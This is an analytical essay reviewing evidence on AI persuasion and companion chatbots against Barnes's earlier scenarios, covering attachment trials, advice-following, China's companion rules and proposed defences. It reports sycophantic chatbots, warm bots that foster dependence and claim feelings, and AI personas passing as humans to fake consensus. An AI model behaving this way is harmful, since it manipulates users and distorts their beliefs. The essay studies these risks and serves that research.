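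The warm versions became less appealing with time, and their lead over the cold ones in how engaging people found them fell from 11 points to 4 by the twentieth session. Even so, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and extreme warmth put people off. Letting the AI remember earlier conversations had little effect on attachment, so a companion may not need the tailoring to its user that Barnes assumed. A month with a warm version did not improve people's emotional or social health.

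At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, which is close to the half in Barnes's definition. Some were probably just being polite, but the odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one conversation, which suggests that politeness only partly explains the goodbyes.

A four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT found less sign of strong bonds. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. After the first week, the average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end. Heavy use may have caused this, but people who were becoming lonelier may also have talked to it more. The trial also had no group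 without a chatbot for comparison. At the same amount of use, people who spoke with ChatGPT's realistic voice were less dependent than those who typed, though the difference was smaller among heavy users.

### Whether people trust AI above their friends

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Most discussed personal matters every other day with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a control group used no chatbot. By the end, people with the agreeable chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people with the neutral chatbot. People with the agreeable chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social interactions, at 5.51 points against 5.70, but they spent no less time with other people.

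A five-day trial by Google DeepMind found an apparently stronger result. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. Afterwards, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Every group used AI, so the trial cannot show how much of this comfort came from the five days of use. Comfort also differs from the trust in Barnes's definition, because someone may find it easier to describe a troubled marriage to a chatbot and still think a counsellor knows more. Giving the chatbot personal information about participants did not make them feel closer to it or accept more of its impossible suggestions.

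People act on what chatbots tell them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of a control group that had discussed hobbies. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. Giving the model access to users' personal information raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. The advice brought no lasting gain in wellbeing over a chat about hobbies.

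Some of this trust may be justified. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked AI advice above the most popular human advice on Reddit. Preferring a chatbot to one's friends is a problem mainly when its answers are worse or when someone else controls what it recommends.

### Whether regular use changes opinions

None of the studies cited here measured how months of regular conversation with an AI change people's political or moral opinions. The trials also involved little contact. Participants in the OpenAI–MIT trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over four weeks, and those in the British trial had at most three and a half hours. A couple can spend longer than that together in one evening. Barnes listed the question of how much partners change each other's opinions as one for research, so nobody knows exactly how much influence a companion bot would need.

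In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, one conversation with an AI moved opinion by about 9 points, and roughly 40% of the effect remained a month later. The argument that companion bots could have more influence over months depends on repeated conversations adding up to some extent, and these trials do not show whether they do. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If a new conversation only restores what has faded, someone who talks to the AI every month never moves more than 9 points. If each conversation adds another 9 points to whatever remains, the total approaches 9/(1 − 0.4), or 15 points. With weekly conversations and the same rate of fading, it approaches 44. Full addition is unlikely, because people run out of new arguments to hear.

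The closest evidence concerns opinions about AI itself. After four weeks, people who had talked to Kirk and colleagues' warm versions scored about 5 points higher than the others on the belief that AI is really conscious. Among people who had only one conversation and answered a month later, the warm versions made no clear difference. Repeated conversations may explain the difference between these results, or the effect of the single conversation may have faded. The warm versions also claimed to have feelings and experiences, so in effect they had been arguing for a month that AI is conscious.

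Sycophancy did not clearly entrench people's views in the three-week American trial. Participants with the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their perspectives than those with the neutral one. These participants discussed personal matters, though, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single sycophantic conversation made people's political views more extreme.

### News, votes and lock-in

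A 2026 Pew Research Center survey found that about half of American adults use chatbots and that 42% of those users, or about a fifth of all adults, search for information with them (reported in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote*, 2026). Searching for information is much broader than getting news, and none of the studies cited here shows how many people let a chatbot choose what news they see.

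Some people ask chatbots about candidates. NPR describes how Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot said it should not tell him how to vote, but offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose. Johnson knew it tended to please him. Other voters used chatbots for minor races that get little press coverage. Barnes expected an assistant to have the most influence on questions like these, because voters have few other sources to check it against.

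In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reports that millions of Americans turn to AI for election information, and that some chatbots get voting facts wrong or recommend candidates. Neither article gives the share of voters who asked a chatbot whom to vote for, so the effect on the 2026 elections is unknown.

Evidence of lock-in is weaker still. Sharma and colleagues found that message limits or the loss of a conversation distressed some heavily dependent users. Johnson uses ChatGPT for meal planning and job hunting as well as politics, and habits like these could make switching inconvenient. But none of the studies cited here tested whether people would leave if offered an equally good rival. Lock-in would matter because a company can quickly change an assistant that people already rely on, as OpenAI did when it released its sycophantic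 update in two days. OpenAI had not intended the sycophancy, which shows that a developer's control is imperfect.

### How many people use companions

In Barnes's pessimistic picture of 2026, nearly all teenagers have tried a romantic chatbot and 30% of young single people have a companion they talk to regularly. The nearest figures use different groups and definitions:

| Group | Use of AI | Share |
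|---|---|---|
| British adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% |
| British adults | The same, every week | 8% |
| British adults | The same, every day | 4% |
| American teenagers | Companionship, highest reported figure | 70% |
| American teenagers | Personal support from chatbots | 12% |
| American young adults | Personal support from chatbots | Over 20% |

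The British figures and the 70% come from Kirk and colleagues (December 2025), and the other two from Ibrahim and colleagues (May 2026). Judging by the 70%, trying a companion seems to have become common among teenagers, but regular use looks well short of Barnes's picture. Younger people are more likely to use AI this way, but even twice the weekly rate for British adults would be only 16%. The rate may be higher among young single people, but none of these figures covers them separately.

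Barnes also expected people to seek out purpose-built companions, but among the British participants who had used AI for company or support, 68% had used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT and only 5% had used a product designed for companionship. General-purpose models are also becoming warmer. In Kirk and colleagues' tests of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, scores for relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Someone who starts using an assistant for work may therefore come to use it as a companion without having looked for one.

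## The scenarios for 2026 and 2031 and the proposed defences

Barnes described a pessimistic, a central and an optimistic scenario, each as it might look in 2026 and in 2031. *Risks from AI persuasion* gives no probabilities for them, so a wrong detail does not refute any of them. Comparing the 2026 details with what has happened can still show which scenario the world now resembles.

| Scenario | By 2026 | By 2031 | How it ends |
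|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Authoritarian states spend billions on AI propaganda and get tech companies to study persuasion through companions. Bots pass as ordinary internet users. | People trust assistants above friends on technical and "big picture" questions. Authoritarian states use AI tutors to instil an ideology. | States, parents and social groups largely control what people believe. Power counts for more than argument, and governments make worse and worse decisions. |
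| Central | States filter information and push gently on minor issues. China bans romantic chatbots. Western governments make assistants pass on official guidance. | Assistants tell people what they want to hear. About 1% of people give money to small AI cults or talk regularly to their bots. | Authoritarian states control their people more firmly, democracies are more polarised, and AI development is heading for an ordinary alignment failure. |
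| Optimistic | State propaganda is clumsy and people mock it. Democracies ban romantic chatbots for minors and may treat therapy-like bots as medical devices. | Assistants avoid contested topics. Outside groups certify truthful AIs, and most people prefer them. | Most of what AI tells people in democracies is roughly true, and propaganda elsewhere convinces few. |

Barnes put required guidance in both the central scenario for 2026 and the pessimistic one for 2031, so it is a poor way to tell the darker scenarios apart. Assistants that avoid contested topics don't appear in the scenarios until 2031, but ChatGPT has already declined to tell at least one American how to vote.

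### How the predictions for 2026 turned out

| Prediction for 2026 | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bots are very hard to tell from ordinary internet users | Pessimistic | Partly happened |
| States get companies to research persuasion | Pessimistic | Cannot be judged |
| States steer gently and filter information | Central | Partly happened |
| China bans romantic chatbots | Central | Partly happened |
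| Western governments require official guidance in assistants | Central | Cannot be judged |
| Democracies ban romantic chatbots for minors | Optimistic | Partly happened, but in China |
| Democracies treat therapy-like bots as medical devices | Optimistic | Cannot be judged |

Barnes's forecast about China came closest to what happened. The Chinese government had already restricted video games and censored media that did not promote traditional family values, and Barnes reasoned that it might treat romantic chatbots the same way. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued rules on AI companions, which took effect on 15 July. The rules cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, according to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), by the law firm Latham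 & Watkins. Companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and need a guardian's consent to offer other humanlike companions to children under 14. Adults can still have a virtual partner, but the rules forbid pornographic content for everyone.

The motive also seems to be the one Barnes expected. *China targets chatbot romances as population crisis deepens* (2026) quotes Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, as saying officials do not want chatbots to take large numbers of people "out of the marriage market". Loneliness among the young is another worry. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI, not with real people. Singer and Sheehan (2026) saw the draft rules as a marked shift in Chinese AI policy, which had previously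 concentrated on controlling online content.

Alibaba and ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, have already disabled some chatbot features in response to the rules. The maximum fine, even when someone comes to harm, is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is trivial for companies of that size. The stronger threat is that regulators can order a company to stop providing the service.

Barnes expected a ban for minors to come from democracies. New York and California both have laws on companion chatbots, but Xin Yanyan's comparison of the Chinese and American approaches, *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), finds that the American laws intervene only to prevent extreme outcomes such as suicide and self-harm, and otherwise let users decide what kind of relationship they want with a machine. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, has called for more comprehensive federal regulation.

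According to this account, neither state law requires assistants to pass on official guidance or treats therapy-like bots as medical devices. These two laws are not enough to judge Western governments by, since rules on elections and health products are usually in other laws. China's rules do cover emotional support, but the safety assessments they require go to the internet regulator and are not a form of medical approval.

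The same rules are relevant to the prediction that states would filter information and gently steer opinion. Companions must not produce content that violates "socialist core values", spreads rumours or promotes "historical nihilism", the party's term for unwelcome accounts of its past. Their training data must also conform to those values. Chinese censorship of chatbots predates these rules. In 2017, companies took down and modified two bots, XiaoBing and BabyQ, after they produced negative statements about the party.

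Filtering therefore exists and is legally required. But it fits the optimistic scenario about as well as the central one, because in Barnes's optimistic scenario for 2026, Chinese companies add censorship filters but do no serious research on persuasion. The scenarios differ on whether chatbots also nudge people on minor issues, which can't be determined from a list of forbidden content.

### Whether states are using AI to persuade

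In Barnes's pessimistic scenario for 2026, states fake majority support for their views. If nobody can tell bots from people, a government can fill a discussion with bot accounts that agree with it, and many readers will think most people share its view, even if no single account is persuasive.

Machines can now pass as people, at least briefly. In a 2025 experiment by Jones and Bergen, people held simultaneous five-minute text chats with a human and a machine, and picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it played a suitable character. The experiment does not show how many of the accounts people meet online are bots. Counts of exposed accounts miss the bots that nobody detected, and AI developers' reports cover only the operations they caught that used their own models. Schroeder and colleagues' *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025) warns that coordinated groups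 of AI personas could manufacture a false consensus, much as Barnes imagined, but this warning is not evidence that they have done so.

Even older operations are hard to interpret. Barnes cited a figure of $1.25 million a month for Russia's Internet Research Agency around the 2016 American election, and thought it very small. A leaked report said that in 2021 troll farms linked to the agency were running many of the largest Facebook pages aimed at particular American groups, such as Black or Christian Americans. Most of the people running them, it said, wanted money and posted whatever got attention. Anyone counting AI accounts today would face the same problem, because a bot that posts divisive material for advertising revenue looks much like one that posts it for a government.

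It is even harder to establish whether states have pushed companies into researching persuasion, because a government would have good reason to keep such a programme secret. China's public rules are some evidence against this, since they forbid companies to induce emotional dependence, but they would not stop the state from running its own programme.

### Whether persuasion arrived first

According to Barnes, persuasive AI could be a danger in its own right if it arrived at least a year before AI that can plan over months. It could also be dangerous in a world that had solved alignment only narrowly and still lacked philosophical competence, and Barnes thought the bigger risks might lie there. This second danger does not depend on which ability comes first, so progress in planning cannot rule it out.

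Barnes's full definition of the later point requires AI that can plan and is also either in wide use or superhuman in some strategically important field, such as hacking, biology or persuasion itself. AI is already in wide use and has beaten expert human persuaders in text conversations, so only the planning requirement is unmet. By late 2026 AI agents can finish long pieces of computer work on their own, but that is still well short of 90% of a chief executive's job.

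Nobody has demonstrated highly competent persuasion, a companion bot or an assistant bot as Barnes defined them. Her condition could still be met, because it requires only that about $100 million of extra work could produce one of these. For example, if AI could plan over months by the middle of 2028, a companion bot would have to be possible by the middle of 2027 for the condition to hold, whether or not anyone had built it.

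A gap of several years looks less likely than it did in 2021, though. Barnes described one only as plausible, in a story where models get far less practice at planning over months than at persuading. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, so the lack of practice has held them back less than in that story. Meanwhile, the persuasion experiments have mostly found effects that fade. If the gap is short, persuasive AI would have little time to reshape society before the goals of more capable systems became the main concern.

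### Decline without a persuader

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a paper by 30 researchers, argues that AI could damage collective reasoning even when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. It describes three mechanisms. The first is persuasion and manipulation, including unintended harm from sycophancy. The second is cognitive offloading, or letting a tool do one's thinking. The third is a feedback loop in which people and AI systems learn from each other's output until both draw on a narrower range of ideas. The researchers expect these mechanisms to strengthen one another. For instance, someone who lets an assistant summarise the news gets less practice at weighing claims and has fewer independent facts to check a persuader against.

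The evidence for persuasion is the work on conversations and companions described earlier. Members of this group, including Hackenburg, Lin, Costello, Rand and Kirk, did much of that work.

The evidence on offloading has improved recently. Earlier studies mostly asked people how they used AI and how well they thought, which cannot show whether one caused the other. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised trials in which people who had used AI help gave up sooner and did worse once they were on their own. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that AI advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they stood to gain from being accurate. This matters for Barnes's argument because people who know they lack an answer are still looking for one. But these experiments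 measure effects only during or soon after a task. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) notes that almost nobody has studied how repeated delegation affects people's ability to deliberate for themselves.

That paper also explains why the feedback loop is hard to break. If many students ask the same chatbot how to structure an argument, their essays grow more alike, some end up online, and developers train the next model on them. A developer can remove AI-written text or pay people for new writing, but those people may already have picked up the chatbot's habits, and cleaning the data does not restore independent thinking. Several experiments have found that people who work with the same model collectively produce a narrower range of ideas and stories than people who work without it.

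Yang and colleagues say that the loops already make ideas more alike and may also fragment society. Both could happen together if everyone uses the same few models and each model agrees with whoever is asking. *Sociopolitical risks of AI* cites an experiment in which people looked for confirmation of their political views more often with AI search than with ordinary search, even when the underlying sources were balanced. Only fragmentation resembles the isolated ideological groups that Barnes feared. If everyone reasons alike, the risk is instead that fewer people might notice a shared mistake.

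### Limiting persuasive systems

Barnes listed four defences: limit how persuasive AI becomes and how long people spend with it, identify manipulative systems and ban or label them, build truthful AI that filters what people read, and help people to resist. She was most hopeful about identifying manipulative systems and about filters. She thought limits would be hard to achieve because everyone was excited about building powerful AI, and she doubted that helping people to resist would scale. Her preference is reasonable because detectors and filters can improve along with the persuaders, whereas people's ability to resist will not improve nearly as fast.

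Barnes wanted AI companies to forbid customers to use their models for persuasion and to avoid promoting such uses themselves. Companies have adopted such rules, but in 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on which dangerous abilities to test for before a release. It left the problem to other measures, including restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Most experiments have found modest effects, which gives some support to the view that persuasion is not yet a severe risk. But usage rules work only after release and only against customers whom the company notices, and they do nothing about models that people can download.

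China has tried to limit the time people spend with AI companions. Services must show a reminder after every two hours of continuous use and let people leave when they ask to. The rules exempt work assistants, question-answering and education, so they mostly don't cover the assistant bots and AI tutors in Barnes's scenarios. China's broader rules on generative AI still apply to these.

### Identifying manipulative systems

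The European Union and China have banned some forms of manipulation by AI. The EU's AI Act forbids purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. China's rules on AI companions forbid emotional manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions against their own interests.

Both laws apply much more clearly to a companion chatbot that persuades a lonely person to hand over their savings than to political persuasion. Suppose a chatbot gives a voter 40 mostly accurate claims in favour of one candidate and leaves out everything on the other side. It may change the vote, but a regulator would struggle to say which technique was deceptive or what harm the voter suffered. The laws may therefore not cover the most effective method in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, which was to supply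 large numbers of facts.

Barnes hoped that AI companies would develop tests for deception and open their systems to outside audits. China requires a kind of audit. A company must complete a safety assessment before launching a companion service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. But the authority that reviews the assessments also enforces "socialist core values", and it is unlikely to object to manipulation on the state's behalf.

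### Filters and the point of no return

This conflict of interest is an example of what Barnes called a "point of no return". Once very persuasive systems are common, whoever controls them can take over any effort to certify AI as truthful and use it for their own agenda. A public that already trusts the persuaders will accept their choice of certifier. Truthful filters can protect people who adopt them before that point, so Barnes thought it important to build the filters and earn people's trust in them early.

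Barnes suggested that developers start by measuring how truthful a model is, then guarantee its truthfulness in narrow situations and widen the guarantee over time. She also suggested that researchers write a better guide for the people who label training data. Other companies might adopt the guide to save themselves the work (AI21, another developer, had copied OpenAI's terms of use). Another proposal was a browser extension that would rewrite articles and videos to keep the ideas but remove the charisma.

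More recent designs put less weight on certifying what is true. *AI for epistemics*, an essay on LessWrong, describes tools that trace where a claim came from, show the evidence it depends on and gather the best arguments on each side. This partly avoids the problem of who decides what is true. The essay also suggests that the larger task may be to make people want accuracy, since a filter does little for someone who prefers flattery.

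Filters carry their own risk, because a trusted filter is very similar to Barnes's assistant bot. Both choose what someone reads, and people believe both on questions they cannot check. The difference is whether the operator is honest, and operators can change or make mistakes, as OpenAI did when it released its sycophantic update. Getting people to adopt a truthful filter early would protect them only as long as someone outside the company kept checking it.

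Even an honest filter could weaken its users' judgement. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that an AI which solves problems before people have put them into words may dull their curiosity, and that one which tailors what they read may keep unfamiliar views from them. In a mathematical model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, accurate AI can do damage by making people rely on it, and a society's shared knowledge collapses below a tipping point. According to a summary by the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, their analysis favours a temporary halt to AI agents while public knowledge recovers, then a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. Barnes, by contrast, proposes spreading accurate AI quickly. The model is theoretical, and a cap on accuracy would be hard to defend to a patient or a pilot. It does suggest, though, that a good filter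 should show people the evidence and leave some of the work to them.

### Helping people to resist

The last defence Barnes proposed included training in critical thinking and ways to check that one is talking to a human. A simple version of this training has since worked better than her doubts would suggest. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning said that AI models can sound confident while being wrong, can be instructed to persuade, and may present only one side. Participants then talked to a chatbot about housing policy in one experiment and about one of 15 political questions in the other. The chatbot argued against their view, or for a randomly chosen side if their view was near the middle.

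The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. Telling people which side the chatbot would take gave no detectable extra protection. The warning did not detectably lower people's general trust in AI, so it seems to have made them wary of this conversation rather than of AI in general.

The 48% figure is imprecise. People with strong opinions often give a milder answer the second time anyway, and the chatbot was pushing most of them towards the middle. If unwarned people moved 8 points and warned people moved 4, but 2 points of each change would have happened without any persuasion, the warning would have cut the real effect from 6 points to 2, or by two thirds. But some warned people may have guessed what the researchers were looking for and reported less change than they felt. The protection was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because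 the chatbots had not moved people very far. The second experiment's result for the general warning alone was borderline.

The result affects estimates of how close AI is to highly competent persuasion. Barnes's test for this starts with a much stronger warning, so experiments on people who weren't warned probably make AI look closer to passing than it is.

Orchinik and Rand measured opinions straight after a single chat. A warning that people see every day for months may become as easy to ignore as a cookie notice, and by then they may trust the AI companion more than the warning. The warning could also make people resist an AI that is right, such as one correcting a conspiracy theory, but the experiments did not test this. Whoever runs a manipulative chatbot has no reason to display the warning, so the law would have to require it, or the browser or phone would have to show it. China already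 makes companion services tell users that they are talking to an AI, but users cannot tell from this whose interests the AI serves.
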